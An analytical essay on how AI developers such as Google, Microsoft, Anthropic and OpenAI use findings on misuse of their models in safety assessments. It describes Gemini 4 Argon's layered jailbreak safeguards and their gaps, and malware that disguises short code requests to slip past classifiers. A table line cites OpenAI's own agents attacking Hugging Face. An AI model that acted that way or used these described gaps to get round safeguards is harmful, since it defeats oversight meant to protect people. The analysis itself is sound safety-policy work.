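Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected cyber defenders at the end of September 2026 and released it more widely about two weeks later, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the executive summary of the accompanying safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber threshold. Google reached the same conclusion about its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about a lower threshold for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

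In the passage that thezvi quotes, Google bases these conclusions on evaluations that found a significant increase in the model's abilities, and it mentions no cases of misuse. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include sections on threat models for hacking and manipulation, where Google could most naturally use its investigators' findings, but no section on threat intelligence. It is unclear whether Google cites those findings in the report or relies on them for any of its conclusions.

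Google's framework requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. For a model that is "approaching" one, Google has to analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. A threat finding could be most useful in such a borderline case. For example, if attackers were already using an earlier Gemini model for most of the work in damaging attacks, Google would have good reason to treat a stronger model as having reached the level.

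Argon's early users could provide only some of the evidence Google needs. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google said it was adjusting the safeguards in response to early testers' feedback. Vetted defenders can report where a safeguard obstructs legitimate work, but they have little reason to behave like criminals. Google also planned to give them a version without the cyber safeguards, and their use of that version can't show whether the safeguards prevent misuse.

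Google is releasing a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same way. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google tested Carbon without safeguards and published strong hacking scores, including 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym. Those scores are evidence of what Carbon can do, but not of how well Google can prevent its misuse.

### What Google changed in Gemini

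Google has repeatedly said that its misuse findings improved Gemini's safeguards. Google (2025) wrote in its November threat report that it had disabled attackers' assets and used intelligence about them to strengthen its classifiers and the model. TechInformed reported that Google DeepMind used the February 2026 findings to harden the model and its classifiers. According to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, Google said in November 2026 that it had strengthened its protections in response to its findings.

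These statements are good evidence that Google's investigators pass their findings to the people who build Gemini's safeguards. They are much weaker evidence that the changes worked, because they don't specify which classifier changed, which requests it now catches or how many it used to miss.

The HONESTCUE malware would be a hard test for a classifier, because one trained to block its harmless-looking request might also block requests from many ordinary programmers. Argon has three layers of protection against jailbreaks, according to Punto Informatico. The first analyses a request and the surrounding conversation, the second looks for dangerous inputs that appear innocent, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop the exchange. These might catch an attacker who disguises his purpose over a long conversation. They would have less information to use if malware sent one short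 request for code. Google hasn't said that it designed any of the layers in response to a particular case.

Google's most specific response is to disable accounts, but its own findings show the limits of this. In May 2026, Google described attackers who registered accounts automatically and cycled through them to exploit free trials and avoid usage limits. A ban does little to hinder such an attacker unless Google also makes new accounts harder to open.

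No Gemini safeguard can prevent the misuse of AI tools that attackers build themselves. Joyce acknowledged that no direct measure can stop attackers from developing such tools, and said that Google monitors the criminal market for them instead. This monitoring can still help Google estimate how many people want such tools and what they already have.

### Microsoft as a seller and a developer

Microsoft's formal policy is its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, which predates OpenAI's May 2026 governance document of the same name. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations, and acting with advanced autonomy. After release, Microsoft relies partly on monitoring for abuse in the services it hosts and on reports from employees, customers and outsiders. This monitoring could bring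 a threat finding into the assessment of a model, but there is no established example of this.

Microsoft's findings are harder to assign to one company's risk assessment. Microsoft develops its own models and sells access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's, through its Azure cloud service. When someone misuses an OpenAI model on Azure, both companies' safeguards may have failed. OpenAI trained the model and is responsible for what it refuses, while Microsoft runs the service and is responsible for customer accounts, content filters and traffic monitoring.

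In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft accused a network of selling stolen access to OpenAI's models. The theft and the delay before anyone noticed it are relevant to Microsoft's account security and monitoring. If the models then complied with requests they should have refused, that is also relevant to OpenAI's safety argument. Microsoft said it had revoked the network's access and strengthened its safeguards, but this does not document a change in any model's risk rating.

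The division could lead both companies to underestimate the risk. Suppose people make 30 serious attempts a year to misuse one of OpenAI's models, 20 through OpenAI's own service and 10 through Azure. If OpenAI counted only the attempts on its own service, its estimate would be a third too low. Microsoft might leave the other 10 out of its assessments because it didn't develop the model. The two companies have shared findings since at least February 2024, but neither has published a rule for which of them must account for a case of misuse on Azure.

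Other developers have the same problem whenever someone else sells their model. After Anthropic banned the operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform, the platform's customers still reached Claude through other companies.

CaptiveCrunch is easier to assign because the attackers used Claude. The help they got from Claude belongs in Anthropic's safety argument, though Microsoft could still use the case in its own threat models.

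### Which uses each company has documented

The table compares what the four companies have documented. "Not established" means no public evidence examined here confirms the use, though a company may well do more internally.

| Company | Choosing tests | Adjusting safeguards | Setting the risk conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, from over 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks | Yes, but only in general terms | Allowed by its framework, no example established |
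| Microsoft | Not established | Yes, after Storm-2139, in general terms | Not established |
| Anthropic | Not established | Yes, including a classifier after the 2025 extortion campaign | No rating known to have changed because of a user's misuse |
| OpenAI | Yes, from its own agents' attack on Hugging Face and from difficult user conversations | Account bans in named cases, otherwise in general terms | No user's misuse cited for the Critical cyber rating |

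The three uses require different amounts of evidence. One reliable case is enough to justify a new test, because the developer only needs to know that an attacker tried something its existing tests don't cover. The case can be unusual, and the attack can have failed. HONESTCUE had no known victims, but it is still a good reason to test whether a model will write parts of a program when malware requests them and hides its purpose.

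To adjust a safeguard, the developer also needs to know how the attacker got past it and how often legitimate users make similar requests. It can learn both from its own logs, which may explain why all four companies can point to at least some such changes.

To reach a conclusion about risk, a developer needs to know, among other things, how many misuse attempts it missed and what the attackers would have achieved without its model. Google's framework allows past misuse to influence that conclusion, but the 12,000 attempts in its catalogue don't show either. Google could estimate how many attempts it misses by having a red team imitate known attackers on Gemini without telling its investigators, then counting how many of the imitations they find.
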